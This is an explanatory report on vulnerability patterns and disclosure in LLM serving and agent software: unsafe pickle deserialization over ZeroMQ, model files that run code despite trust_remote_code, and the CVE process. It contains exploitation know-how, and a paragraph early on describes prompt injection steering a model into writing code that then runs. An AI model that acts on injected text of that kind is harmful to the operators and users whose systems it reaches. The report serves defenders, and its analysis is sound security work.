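# Denial of Service and Remote Code Execution in LLM Serving and Agent Software: Vulnerability Patterns and Disclosure

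## How models are served and how flaws are reported

A large language model (LLM) is a file of numbers called weights. A serving engine is a program that loads the weights onto graphics processors (GPUs), runs text through them, and answers many users' requests over a network. It usually runs alongside other network programs. An LLM gateway is a proxy between applications and model providers that holds keys, routes requests and tracks cost. An agent framework connects a model to tools, code and data so that its output leads to actions. All of these programs accept data from people their operators don't know, and in 2025 and 2026 security researchers found many flaws in how they handle it.

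The most serious of those flaws lead to denial of service or remote code execution. Denial of service makes a service unavailable or unusably slow for its other users. Remote code execution lets an attacker run code of their choice on someone else's machine over a network.

A few projects come up repeatedly. vLLM and SGLang are open-source serving engines, written mostly in Python and built for data-centre GPUs. llama.cpp is a serving engine written in C and C++ that can also run models on a laptop. Triton is NVIDIA's general-purpose model server, which handles image and speech models as well as language models. Ray spreads Python programs over a cluster of machines, and vLLM can use it to do this. LiteLLM is a gateway that gives users one interface to many model providers. Langflow is an agent framework in which users build a workflow by connecting boxes on a screen.

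### One request, from gateway to action

Suppose an employee asks a company's chat assistant about an invoice and attaches a photograph of it. The assistant's web application sends the question to the gateway as an HTTP request. The gateway checks the application's key, decides whether to send the request to an outside provider or to a model the company runs itself, and records the cost. If the request were going to an outside provider, the gateway would add that provider's key from its store. This company runs its model on vLLM, so the gateway forwards the request to vLLM's HTTP server.

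vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes the next steps. An API server process reads the request, loads the photograph, and uses a tokenizer to split the text into tokens, the short numbered pieces that a model works on. It then sends everything to a separate process, the engine core, over ZeroMQ, a messaging library that serving engines use between their processes and machines.

The engine core runs the scheduler, which picks the requests to advance in the next step. GPUs are efficient only when they work on many requests at once, so the scheduler groups requests into a batch that advances together, typically by one token per request per step. The core also manages the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for text already processed. The engine reuses these results and may share them between requests. If two users' prompts open with the same instructions, the engine needs to process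 that opening only once. A worker process on each GPU loads its share of the model's weights and does the arithmetic. The new tokens then return to the API server, which streams them to the employee as text.

Even a small installation therefore consists of several programs that exchange messages. vLLM runs as six processes on four GPUs, and one layout for eight GPUs has 17. Large models run across several machines. The maintainers give the example of a model with 405 billion parameters, whose weights take up about 810 gigabytes. Split across 16 GPUs, that is roughly 50 gigabytes each, and a standard server holds only eight such GPUs. Mini-SGLang, a compact relative of SGLang, has a similar design, with separate processes for the API server, tokenizer and scheduler, and ZeroMQ carrying the control messages.

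If the assistant is an agent, the agent framework checks the model's reply for a tool call before passing anything to the employee. The call might be a search of the supplier database or a few lines of Python to add up the invoice. If the reply contains a call, the framework runs it and sends the result back to the model as a new request, repeating this until the model produces a final answer.

### Where outside data comes in

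The simplest way for an attacker to get data into these programs is to send a request. Besides the question, a request carries options, such as how many alternative answers to produce or what format they must fit. Some options multiply the engine's work or feed text to a parser. According to vLLM's *Security*, the engine's optional API key protects only web addresses that begin with certain prefixes. Other addresses on the same HTTP server need no key, including some that pause generation or abort requests in progress. The maintainers recommend placing another server in front of vLLM that forwards only requests to approved addresses.

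Media files carry the same risks as any untrusted file, plus another when users can send a link for the server to fetch. The link can point to an address inside the company's network that outsiders cannot reach, an attack called server-side request forgery. It can also point to a very large file. Compressed images and audio can expand to gigabytes when decoded, so vLLM by default rejects remote files above 256 megabytes and audio longer than ten minutes.

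Model files are a less obvious attack route. Operators download them from public sites such as Hugging Face. Some use pickle, Python's built-in object format, which can run code while Python rebuilds an object from it. Others come with Python files that the engine has to import before the model will work. Loading a downloaded model can therefore carry the same risk as running a downloaded program.

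The same danger exists when machines exchange messages. The sender turns program objects into bytes, and the receiver turns the bytes back into objects, a step called deserialization. If the format is pickle, anyone who can deliver a message to the receiver can run code on it. The vLLM maintainers warn that all traffic between the machines of a deployment is insecure by default. vLLM relies on PyTorch's distributed library, which has no authorization, sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections from anywhere. PyTorch's developers chose this design partly for speed and intend the library for internal networks only, so the safety of a cluster may depend on one firewall rule.

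Finally, the model's own output counts as outside data. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker places text where the model will read it, such as in a web page or an invoice, and may be able to steer what the model writes. If a program then runs the model's text as code, the attacker has reached the machine without sending it a request. vLLM has an optional tool that runs model-written Python in a container, a partly isolated environment on the same machine. The container uses the host's network settings by default, so that code may be able to reach internal services, including the unprotected ports between machines.

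### Why the damage is greater than on a web server

A crash is more disruptive for an LLM serving engine than for a well-run website. The website has many inexpensive copies of its server, each handling short requests, and a failed copy restarts in seconds, so few visitors notice. A serving engine handles longer requests, and few operators keep spare GPUs idle because GPUs are expensive and scarce. A restarted engine must reload its weights, which take up hundreds of gigabytes for the largest models, before it can answer requests. Because users share a batch and a scheduler, one request that crashes or stalls the engine core interrupts everyone else's. Running several engines behind a gateway reduces the disruption, although an attacker can send the same request to each.

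The vLLM maintainers say the engine does not isolate customers who share a server process, and they advise giving each customer who needs isolation a separate instance. This advice is sound, but it requires more GPUs, and the purpose of sharing is to save GPUs.

Remote code execution is serious on any server. On one that runs an LLM, an intruder may be able to steal the model's weights, which may be a company's most valuable secret, or change them to alter how the model behaves. The intruder may also be able to read users' prompts as they pass through memory. A gateway holds keys for every provider it connects to, and whoever steals them can run up bills in the owner's name.

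Credentials also spread within a cluster. When vLLM runs on several machines through Ray, it copies the main process's environment variables to every worker, except those on a short exclusion list that the operator can extend. Operators often keep passwords and access tokens in these variables. The maintainers argue that anyone who can connect to a Ray cluster can already run code on any machine in it, so withholding the variables would protect little. That seems right for Ray, but it does not help an operator who put the GPU workers in a separate, less trusted zone and assumed that the credentials would not be copied there.

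### From private report to public notice

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately and publishing it at an agreed time, normally with a fix, because a public warning without a fix may help attackers more than users. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, mediates between finders and vendors. Its *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* divides the work among a finder, a reporter (often the same person), a vendor, a deployer who has to install the fix, and sometimes a coordinator. For open-source software, the vendor's role falls to the maintainers, who run the project and decide what to fix and release.

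A typical case begins on GitHub, where maintainers can turn on a private form for vulnerability reports. If they have not, GitHub's *Coordinated disclosure of security vulnerabilities* directs the reporter to the project's security policy or, if there is none, to a public message that asks for a contact and gives no details of the flaw. The maintainers then triage the report by checking whether the problem is real and how urgent it is. They can accept the report, ask more questions or reject it.

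After accepting a report, maintainers write the fix in private, usually inside a draft advisory that only they and invited helpers can open. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, notes in its *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* that few people see a private change, so it may fail to fix the flaw or may cause new problems. When the group wrote the guide, GitHub's private copies of a project also could not run the project's automated tests.

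Meanwhile, the maintainers usually request a CVE, a public identifier for a known vulnerability. The non-profit MITRE runs the CVE programme with funding from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, but most identifiers come from other organisations with authority over a particular field or product. There were 502 of these numbering authorities at the end of March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). One of them, GitHub, assigns identifiers to projects that request them through a draft advisory, which can take one to three days. MITRE assigns identifiers when no other authority covers the product. Having a CVE does not indicate how severe a flaw is.

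The parties keep the flaw private until the agreed date, a period known as an embargo. Most security professionals aim to deal with a verified flaw within 90 days, according to GitHub's *What to do when you receive a vulnerability report*. Some projects also warn cloud providers in advance through a restricted mailing list, though OpenSSF thinks most projects can do without one. Embargoes sometimes leak, and the risk grows as more people know and as the wait lengthens. Evidence that attackers are already using the flaw is a strong reason to publish early. GitHub considers it acceptable for reporters to publish on their own after a time if maintainers do not reply or ask for too long a delay.

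The number of reports is now straining this custom. Abdullahi's *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026) reports that the 2026 CVE count had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the total for 2025. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, have responded by partly abandoning the embargo. Since 26 October, they have required reporters to post flaws of low or medium severity directly in the public repository, and they handle only more severe flaws privately (Clubic, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, 2026).

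### What an advisory contains

An advisory is a public notice of a flaw that gives the affected versions, severity, effect and fix. For example, *CVE-2026-48746* (2026), a record in the open vulnerability database OSV, describes a flaw in vLLM that was present from version 0.3.0 until it was fixed in 0.22.0. The flaw let callers use the API without the key that the operator had set, because of how the web framework under vLLM relied on the web server beneath it. GitHub assigned the CVE.

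The record also has the label CWE-444. CWE is the standard list of software weakness types, and CWE-444 covers programs that interpret the same HTTP request inconsistently. A CWE label describes the mistake in the code, not the resulting harm. For example, deserialization of untrusted data is CWE-502 whether it causes a crash or lets an attacker take control of the machine.

CVSS is a standard formula that scores a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10. Its inputs are ratings of how an attack works (how close the attacker must be, how difficult the attack is and what prior access it requires) and of how badly it harms confidentiality, integrity and availability. Very different vulnerabilities can have similar scores, as two records for vLLM show. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026) concerns remote code execution and has a score of 8.0. The attacker must be on a neighbouring network and have some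 basic access, and the harm is high in all three respects. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026) has a score of 7.5. The attacker needs only a network connection, and the rating counts harm to availability alone, although the record's title mentions data exposure.

Neither score reflects how many people run the affected set-up. The code-execution flaw affects only an older vLLM engine, which has been off by default since version 0.8.0, and only when it runs one model across several machines in a way the maintainers did not expect to be common.

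After a CVE is published, databases add to its record. The best known is the National Vulnerability Database, run by the US standards agency NIST. Its analysts "enrich" a CVE with a CVSS score, a CWE label and a machine-readable list of affected products. They used to attempt this for every CVE. But submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and since 15 April 2026 the analysts have enriched only priority groups and no longer routinely add their own score when the CVE's assigner has supplied one (NIST, 2026). Users can still request a score by email. For many flaws, the only score on file is now the one that came with the advisory, which nobody has checked independently.

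### Patching

The last step, applying the fix, falls to whoever runs the software. CISA keeps the KEV catalogue, a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. In June 2026, a new directive from CISA (2026) changed how US federal agencies must use the catalogue. Urgency now depends on whether the machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate the exploit and how much control they would gain. The CVSS score is not among the criteria. If a flaw meets all four, agencies must fix it within three days and check for earlier intrusion.

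Few organisations fix flaws nearly that quickly. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports Verizon figures, cited by CISA officials, showing that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the catalogue's flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median time to a full fix rose to 43 days. Attackers, meanwhile, are exploiting flaws sooner. Clubic reports that the security company VulnCheck put the median time from a flaw's publication to its first exploitation at 120 days in 2025 and 80 days in the first half of 2026. The three-day rule should still be manageable, because at one large agency that CISA examined, it applied to 1% of vulnerabilities, and 60% could wait until the next system upgrade.

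## Unsafe messages between machines: one flaw copied across serving engines

Between 2024 and 2026, security researchers found much the same flaw in nine projects that serve language models or help serve them. Each project received messages over ZeroMQ without checking who had sent them, and used pickle to turn the messages back into Python objects. This combination was much more dangerous than either choice alone, because it let anyone who could send the program a message run code on a GPU server without a password.

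### Why rebuilding an object runs the sender's code

JSON, a common text format for messages, is safe to decode because a sender can express only simple data such as numbers, text, lists and tables of named values. Pickle can store almost any Python object, including objects of classes that programmers define themselves. It stores instructions for making the object, which the receiver carries out in order. These typically involve finding a class or function by name and calling it with the supplied arguments.

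To rebuild a date, for instance, pickle calls the code that makes dates. It cannot distinguish that call from a harmful one, and a sender can name any function that the receiving program can import, including functions that start other programs. Unpickling a stranger's message therefore amounts to running a stranger's script with all the privileges of the receiving process. Calling functions is pickle's intended behavior, and it is useful in programs that read back data they wrote themselves.

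Some developers checked what they had received, but too late. LMDeploy, a serving engine from the InternLM project, can divide its work between machines that read prompts and machines that write answers, which is known as disaggregated serving. One machine computes the KV cache for a prompt, another copies it, and a short message then lets the first machine free the memory. According to Lutra Security's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* (2026), LMDeploy checked that the object it had received was a memory-freeing request. But the check came after LMDeploy had rebuilt the object from the message, and rebuilding it ran any hostile call the sender had included.

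LMCache, which stores KV caches outside the engine so that several processes can share them, had the same flaw. Its messages used MessagePack, a compact binary format that normally carries only data, like JSON, but one kind of field held a pickled object. According to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026), the server unpickled that object while it was still reading the message's arguments, before it checked the message's type. The flaw was easy to miss because a search of the code for the main message format would have found a safe one.

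### How engines came to listen for such messages

The Python library for ZeroMQ makes this design easy to adopt. Its recv_pyobj() function receives a message and unpickles it in one step, so developers can pass Python objects between processes without defining a message format or updating it when the objects change.

This is often tolerable on a single machine, because anyone who can write to a program's private channels can usually run code there anyway. Once a model needs several machines, the same messages have to cross a network. ZeroMQ includes CurveZMQ, which lets the two ends of a connection authenticate each other, but a program has to turn it on. The developers of these engines mostly did not, probably because they expected only their own machines to be on the network.

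The address a program listens on matters as much as what the program accepts. A server in a cluster may have one address on a private network and another that many more people can reach. A program can listen on one of them, on all of them, or only on localhost, the address a machine uses to connect to itself. Listening on all of them is easiest for whoever sets up the cluster, because the connection works whichever address the other machines use.

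vLLM's integration with Mooncake, a system for moving KV caches between machines, had this problem in 2025. Corgea's *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration* reproduces the project's March advisory, in which the maintainers explain that the connection was open to the network by design, since disaggregated serving requires it. It also listened on every interface, and operators had no setting that would confine it to a private network. About six weeks later, the maintainers published a second flaw in the same integration. GitLab's *CVE-2025-32444* (2025) describes it as similar to the first, with pickle again running over unsecured sockets on all interfaces. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-42* (2025) dates it from version 0.6.5 until the fix in 0.8.5. The first repair had evidently left another route to the same function.

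Relying on a private network is understandable, and the PyTorch library beneath vLLM also relies on one. But it means an intruder who has taken over an unimportant program inside the network can go straight on to the GPU machines.

### ShadowMQ

The security company Oligo Security first noticed the pattern in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building and running applications on its Llama models. It told Meta on 24 September, and Meta released a fix, version 0.0.41, on 10 October, according to TechRadar's *Meta Llama LLM security flaw could let hackers easily breach systems*. Oligo's researchers then looked for the same combination elsewhere and found it in five more projects. They published the whole series in November 2025 under the name ShadowMQ. By then the six development teams had responded in very different ways:

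| Project | Identifier | Response by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Relied on a newer engine, already the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added message authentication |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with MessagePack |
| SGLang | None | Partial fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None | No fix |

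Oligo attributes the spread to copied code, and the evidence for this is good in part of the series. The vulnerable file in SGLang opens with the comment "Adapted from vLLM". Max Server, an engine from the commercial company Modular, borrowed the same unsafe decoding logic from both vLLM and SGLang.

The evidence of copying is thinner for the other projects. Oligo reports "nearly identical unsafe patterns" in all of them, but it does not show that NVIDIA's or Microsoft's developers took the code from another project. The Hacker News called the Llama Stack flaw the root cause, but it seems to have confused the order in which the flaws were found with the order in which the code was copied, since Oligo does not trace any other project's code back to Llama Stack. A simpler explanation for the remaining cases is that developers who want to send Python objects over ZeroMQ each find the same convenient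 function on their own. Oligo observes that the function's documentation gave little warning, and that code-writing tools such as ChatGPT repeat common examples whether or not they are safe.

If the function is the cause, rather than copying alone, a project's maintainers have to search their own code for that function as well as check the origin of their files.

Oligo also tried to measure exposure by searching the internet for the recognisable sequence of bytes that opens every ZeroMQ connection. It found thousands of sockets, some of which, it says, clearly belonged to production inference servers. This shows that some operators leave such sockets open to the internet, but it is a poor guide to how many servers attackers could have taken over this way. Many programs unrelated to language models use ZeroMQ, a socket that answers may receive only harmless formats, and Oligo gives no count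 for the engines on its list. The search also could not find sockets open only to a company's internal network, where most clusters probably are. Oligo sells software that detects this kind of attack, so it had some reason to present the number at its most alarming, though the flaws exist whatever the number is.

### What each response removed

Changing the message format, as Meta and Modular did, removes the code execution itself. A JSON or MessagePack decoder produces data and has no instruction for calling a function, so a type check after decoding works as intended. Developers have to describe every kind of message and remove every remaining use of pickle, which can easily survive inside a safe format, as the LMCache case shows. A new format also doesn't restrict who can send messages. A stranger who can reach the socket can still send well-formed ones, and could perhaps cancel work or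 feed the engine false data, depending on what the messages control.

NVIDIA kept pickle and authenticated the messages. TensorRT-LLM, its engine for running language models on its own GPUs, has used HMAC since version 0.18.2. The sender uses a secret key shared with the receiver to compute a short code from each message. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the codes differ. If the receiver does this before unpickling, an outsider without the key cannot get a forged message unpickled.

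HMAC does not stop an attacker who has the key. If one machine in the cluster is compromised, or if too many people can read the configuration file that holds the key, an attacker could sign hostile messages that the other machines will run. HMAC also does not encrypt messages, so anyone who can listen in can read them. Oligo recommends that developers avoid pickle for untrusted data and also authenticate the connection, and doing both is clearly better than doing only one. A team with time for only one should probably replace pickle with a safer format, because preventing code execution then no longer depends on keeping a key secret.

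Oligo lists vLLM's flaw, which affected multi-machine deployments of the older engine, V0, as fixed by the move to V1, while The Hacker News describes it as "not fixed" but addressed by the change of default. The second description is more exact. V1 was already the default when Oligo disclosed the flaw in May 2025, so the maintainers were pointing to a change they had made for other reasons. That change protected everyone who kept the default, but turning V0 back on, in a release that still included it, brought back the flaw. It was defensible for the maintainers not to spend time on code they planned to abandon, but a reader who sees the word "fixed" could easily assume that upgrading was enough.

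SGLang's maintainers acknowledged Oligo's analysis and made changes that Oligo considered incomplete. SGLang had further pickle flaws in 2026, including one published in July that INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) describes as another unauthenticated ZeroMQ socket. Sarathi-Serve, a Microsoft research system, had no fix. A research prototype probably has few production users, but other developers may well borrow from it, and an engine adapted from it will include any flaws its authors left unfixed. Neither the SGLang flaw Oligo analyzed nor the one in Sarathi-Serve had a CVE in November 2025, so a scanner that matches installed software against published identifiers would not have warned operators.

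### The same flaw in 2026

The ShadowMQ report did not lead every project to search its own code. The next case was KTransformers, which runs large models on consumer and data-centre hardware. OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026), published on 23 April, describes a scheduler that listened on all interfaces, required no authentication and unpickled any message it received. The flaw affects the optional balance_serve mode in versions "through 0.5.3".

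Some readers took "through 0.5.3" to mean that the next version was safe. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-34754* gives the affected versions as those before 0.5.4 and recommends anything newer than 0.5.3. But on 20 July a second CVE appeared for what looks like the same scheduler socket. OSV's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026) lists versions through 0.6.3 as vulnerable, and its list of affected releases goes from 0.5.3 to 0.6.1, with no 0.5.4. Most likely "through 0.5.3" marked the newest version that the finder had examined. An operator who followed the advice in spring and installed 0.6.1 was still exposed for the next three months. The July record identifies the fix by a code change rather than a release, so operators have to check that their version contains that change.

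Three months is a long time for software of this kind. CipherWatch's *KTransformers AI Inference Framework Exposes Unauthenticated RCE via Pickle Deserialization* reports that attackers exploited a server-side request forgery flaw in LMDeploy within 13 hours of its disclosure, in the same week as the first KTransformers CVE.

LMDeploy's own pickle flaw, CVE-2026-76850, followed on 19 August. LMDeploy's HTTP server let a caller link the engine to another machine by giving that machine's address, and the engine then connected to it and unpickled what it received. Unless the operator had set API keys, which LMDeploy does not require by default, anyone who could reach the HTTP server could do this. The usual advice to put a firewall in front of the ZeroMQ port would not have helped, because the engine opened the connection itself. Only restricting outgoing connections or access to the HTTP server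 could have stopped the attack. Deployments that did not use disaggregated serving were not vulnerable.

The flaw affects versions from 0.9.2 up to, but not including, 0.16.0. MITRE's *CVE-2026-76850* links to a patch that replaces pickle with JSON for these messages. HOL's *CVE-2026-76850* suggests that operators who cannot upgrade at once set API keys, which cover the linking requests, but warns that keys do not replace the fix. Keys are still worth having after the upgrade, because JSON prevents the code execution but does not by itself control who may tell an engine where to connect.

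The latest of the three, CVE-2026-105192 in LMCache, became public on 7 October without a fix. The security company JFrog found it and gave it a severity score of 9.8. The flaw dates from version 0.3.9, released in October 2025, a month before Oligo published ShadowMQ, and it remained for almost a year afterwards. It affects only the mode in which LMCache runs as a separate server. By default that server listens on localhost, where other machines cannot reach it. But the server is meant to share a cache, possibly among several machines, and the project's own example configuration for Kubernetes, a system for running containers across a cluster, made it listen on every network interface. In the official container images it also ran as root, the account with full control inside the container.

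JFrog could only advise operators to keep the server off any address that outsiders could reach. A firewall would reduce the danger, but any machine it let through could still run code on the server. JFrog also offered no way to tell whether a server had already been attacked.

LMCache's maintainers have fixed the flaw. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), which draws on the GitHub advisory of 16 October, gives version 0.5.6 as the first safe release. Release candidates of 0.5.6 are still vulnerable. According to OffSeq's machine-written analysis, the maintainers removed pickle, allowed only a fixed list of message types, changed the example deployments to listen on localhost, and stopped running the containers as root. The message format also changed, so operators will probably have to upgrade the cache server at the same time as the engines that use it.

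The record classifies the flaw as CWE-306, missing authentication, while the LMDeploy flaw is labeled as deserialization of untrusted data, though both labels fit both flaws. OffSeq does not list authentication among the changes, so an operator who makes the new server listen on a shared network should assume that a stranger there can still send it messages, even if those messages can no longer run code.

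vuln.today's *Lmcache* lists four further LMCache CVEs from 7 October, all for HTTP services that required no login in versions up to 0.5.5. The most severe let a caller run Python code through a feature meant for executing scripts, without using pickle, and another exposed credentials held in environment variables. Of the five LMCache CVEs, vuln.today marks only the pickle flaw as patched. In the 0.5.6 release candidates, however, an administration server that had listened on every interface by default now listens only on the local machine.

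## Model files that run code despite a setting that forbids it

An attacker who cannot reach any port on a GPU server may still be able to run code on it by publishing a model that someone loads there. Operators cannot refuse every model that comes with Python files, because some model designs need those files.

### Why a model comes with code

Early neural networks consisted of standard layers, so other people's software could rebuild a network from a short file listing its layers and their sizes. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a file stopped being enough once researchers began inventing their own forms of attention (the step in which a model relates tokens to one another) and their own ways of marking a token's position. A team with a new design has to publish the Python that applies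 the weights, or every user has to rewrite it.

Relying on tags and file names, Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories (1.74%). The share was higher on two smaller sites, OpenCSG (3.20%) and ModelScope (4.65%). Although these percentages are small, the repositories include well-known models such as DeepSeek-R1, and operators who adopt new model designs soon after release are probably more likely than most to encounter custom code.

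Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library for loading models, is the usual way to run such code, and both vLLM and SGLang rely on it. If a repository's configuration file refers to a Python file, Transformers can download and import that file, which runs it with all the privileges of the importing program. Operators who accept the publisher's code can allow this by turning on the trust_remote_code setting. When the setting is off, as it is by default, Transformers should use only the code already in the library and return an error if the model needs more.

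With trust_remote_code off, a stranger's repository is supposed to be only data, and the worst it can do is fail to load or contain a bad model. According to the *text-generation-inference documentation*, Hugging Face's serving engine stopped converting pickle weights automatically in version 2.0 unless the operator turns this setting on, because the setting already represents how far the operator trusts the publisher.

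### How vLLM broke the promise

The vLLM maintainers published the first of four flaws on 1 December 2025, as CVE-2025-66448. It concerned Nemotron Nano VL, an NVIDIA model that reads images as well as text. The configuration for the model's image-handling part can name a Python class, which vLLM fetched and ran without checking the setting. OSV's *vLLM vulnerable to remote code execution via transformers_utils/get_config* explains that an attacker could publish a harmless-looking model whose configuration pointed to a second, malicious repository. An operator who read every file in the first repository would have found no code. Version 0.11.1 fixed the flaw. According to the security company Miggo, the maintainers did this by deleting the whole configuration class.

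CVE-2026-22807 followed in January. While choosing which of its built-in implementations fit the model at startup, vLLM loaded the code referenced in the model's configuration, again regardless of the setting. OSV's *vLLM affected by RCE via auto_map dynamic module loading during model initialization* (2026) lists the affected versions as 0.10.1 up to the fix in 0.14.0. The code ran before the server accepted any requests, so the attacker did not need access to the API, and neither an API key nor a firewall against incoming connections would have prevented the attack.

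The third flaw, CVE-2026-27893, was in vLLM's own files for two model families, Nemotron VL and Kimi K2.5. Both files used Transformers to load a component of the model with the setting hardcoded to "true", which overrode an operator's "false". The developers probably did this so that components that need their publisher's code would load for everyone. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) proposes passing on the operator's choice and stopping with a clear error if the model needs code that the operator has not allowed. vLLM fixed the flaw in version 0.18.0. Before then, avoiding the two genuine models would not have fully protected operators, because a repository declares its own model type and an attacker could declare either one.

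### Why an assert is no security check

The fourth flaw, CVE-2026-41523, also let a configuration file choose what code vLLM ran, though it did not involve trust_remote_code. The configuration of some text-scoring models names their activation function, a simple mathematical step applied to a layer's output. vLLM imported and called whatever had that name. As a safeguard, a developer had added one line asserting that the name belonged to PyTorch's own neural-network modules.

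Python's assert statement is a debugging aid. It states a condition that must be true if the rest of the program is correct, and Python stops with an error if the condition is false. Because a correct program never fails an assertion, Python has an optimised mode that leaves these statements out. A security check has to run every time, because it tests outside data that may be hostile even when the program has no mistakes. vLLM's check was an assert statement, so it did not run in optimised mode, even though the source code contained it, with a message about "security reasons". Tests run in the normal mode would have passed.

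The advisory, which Corgea's *vLLM* reproduces, suggests replacing the assert with an ordinary condition that raises an error, because Python keeps those in every mode. The mistake is old. The advisory cites a 2017 flaw in the login library pysaml2 and the decision by the developers of Django, a web framework, to replace all their assert-based security checks. Bandit, a tool that scans Python code for risky patterns, warns about every assert statement, but most are harmless. When Siddiq and colleagues ran Bandit on the custom code on Hugging Face, asserts made up 74,298 of its findings, or 78%. A developer reading such a list could easily miss the one assert that guards an import.

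An attack worked only if the victim ran vLLM in optimised mode and loaded a malicious cross-encoder, a type of model that scores two texts together. According to the advisory, operators do use optimised mode in production, though it gives no figure. The advisory describes the result as arbitrary code execution but doesn't explain how the attacker's code would reach the server. The import function it shows looks up modules that Python can already find on the machine and downloads nothing, so the flaw may be harder to exploit than the other three. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists 0.22.0 as the first fixed version.

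### One rule, enforced in many places

An operator who installed version 0.11.1 in December was still exposed through the start-up code, and one who installed 0.14.0 was exposed through the two model files. The earliest version affected by CVE-2026-27893 is 0.10.1, so at least one of its faulty lines was apparently already present when the maintainers made both earlier repairs.

An operator sets trust_remote_code once, but developers must pass the value along every time vLLM asks Transformers to load something, and nothing warns them if they forget it or overwrite it. The import function behind the assert flaw has the same weakness, because it checks nothing itself and, according to Corgea, about 20 places in vLLM call it. A sturdier design would put the check inside the function that fetches or imports code, so that no caller could skip it.

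Even then, vLLM would still depend on Transformers, which has also let model files run code despite the setting. OSV's *Policy Bypass in LightGlue Nested Config Resolution in huggingface/transformers* (2026) reports that when version 5.2.0 loaded LightGlue, a model that matches points between images, it read the value of trust_remote_code from the downloaded configuration file, so an attacker who supplied that file could choose whether their own code was trusted.

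A more widespread case, CVE-2026-4372, affected Transformers from 4.56.0 until 5.3.0. The library copied every field of the configuration file into its own settings, including an internal one that could name a package of GPU code to download and import. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* counts about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions in six months. However, the attack required an optional package called kernels, which had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. Pluto, which found the flaw, argues that this requirement concentrated the risk on GPU servers instead of reducing it. Pluto is probably right that the exposed systems were mainly GPU servers. The kernels figure is still the better guide to how many systems were exposed, and even that figure includes automated downloads.

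In SGLang versions up to 0.5.9, if an operator loaded a tokenizer with remote code disallowed and Transformers returned its generic fallback, SGLang loaded the tokenizer again with remote code allowed. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-7669 Detail*, it did not log that it had done so.

### Was CVE-2026-4944 an incomplete fix, or a second number?

Another vLLM record, CVE-2026-4944, appeared on 28 May 2026. Lutra Security's *Hardcoded trust_remote_code=True in vllm-project/vllm Bypasses User Security Control* (2026) reproduces the record, which describes the flaw as "an incomplete fix" for CVE-2025-66448 and CVE-2026-22807.

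That phrase covers two situations. In the first, the patch fails on the path that the finder reported. This happened to vLLM in 2025, when the maintainers tried to make pickle weights safe by turning on a PyTorch option that loads only weights. GitLab's *CVE-2025-24357 Malicious model remote code execution fix bypass with PyTorch < 2.6.0* (2025) records that the option gave no protection on older versions of PyTorch, so the original attack still worked there. In the second, the patch works, but the setting is not enforced on other paths. The advisory for CVE-2026-27893 confirms that both earlier fixes were in place and that the hardcoded lines were on different paths, so the old attacks would have failed in 2026. Repeating the old attack is enough to catch a failed patch, but maintainers can find the remaining paths only by searching for every place where the program loads code.

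CVE-2026-4944 was not a new path either. It names the same two files as CVE-2026-27893, the same hardcoded value and the same pair of earlier flaws. MITRE's *vLLM's hardcoded trust_remote_code=True in NemotronVL and KimiK25 bypasses user security opt-out* (2026) is the official record of the earlier number, and the two compare as follows:

| | CVE-2026-27893 | CVE-2026-4944 |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned by | GitHub | huntr, a bug-bounty platform |
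| Reserved | 24 February 2026 | 26 March 2026 |
| Published | 26 March 2026 | 28 May 2026 |
| Affected versions | 0.10.1 up to the fix in 0.18.0 | Up to "latest", with 0.14.1 named |
| Weakness type | Failure of a protection mechanism | Path traversal |
| Severity | 8.8 | 8.8 |

The two records almost certainly describe the same flaw under different numbers. Version 0.14.1 falls inside the range that 0.18.0 repaired, and the later record describes no defect missing from the earlier one. Neither description mentions the other's number. The later record is also less accurate. It refers to path traversal, an unrelated kind of flaw in which an attacker tricks a program into opening files outside a permitted folder. Its reference to "latest" was already out of date when it was published, two months after GitHub's record had named the fixed release. A scanner that relies on the later record could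 keep flagging servers that their operators have already patched.

The duplicate probably arose because somebody reported the flaw through two channels that can each issue CVE numbers. The finder of the assert flaw did this, reporting it to huntr on 2 April and then through a GitHub advisory because vLLM's security policy prefers GitHub. Red Hat, which sells products containing vLLM, has a separate page for the second number, so the duplicate creates extra work downstream. Counting the duplicates as one flaw, vLLM has had three bypasses of trust_remote_code, plus the closely related assert flaw.

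A second CVE number is sometimes justified. For a bypass in Diffusers, Hugging Face's image-generation library, the advisory in the GCVE database includes an argument that the defect is distinct from an earlier one and needs its own CVE. Nobody seems to have made that argument for CVE-2026-4944.

### A template inside a weights file

Operators who distrust pickle often choose GGUF, a format popularized by llama.cpp that packs a model's weights and settings into one file. The settings can include a chat template, a short program in the template language Jinja2 that arranges messages in the layout the model was trained on. Jinja2 has a sandboxed mode that keeps templates from accessing the rest of Python, but SGLang used the ordinary mode when it prepared text for reranking (sorting documents by relevance to a query).

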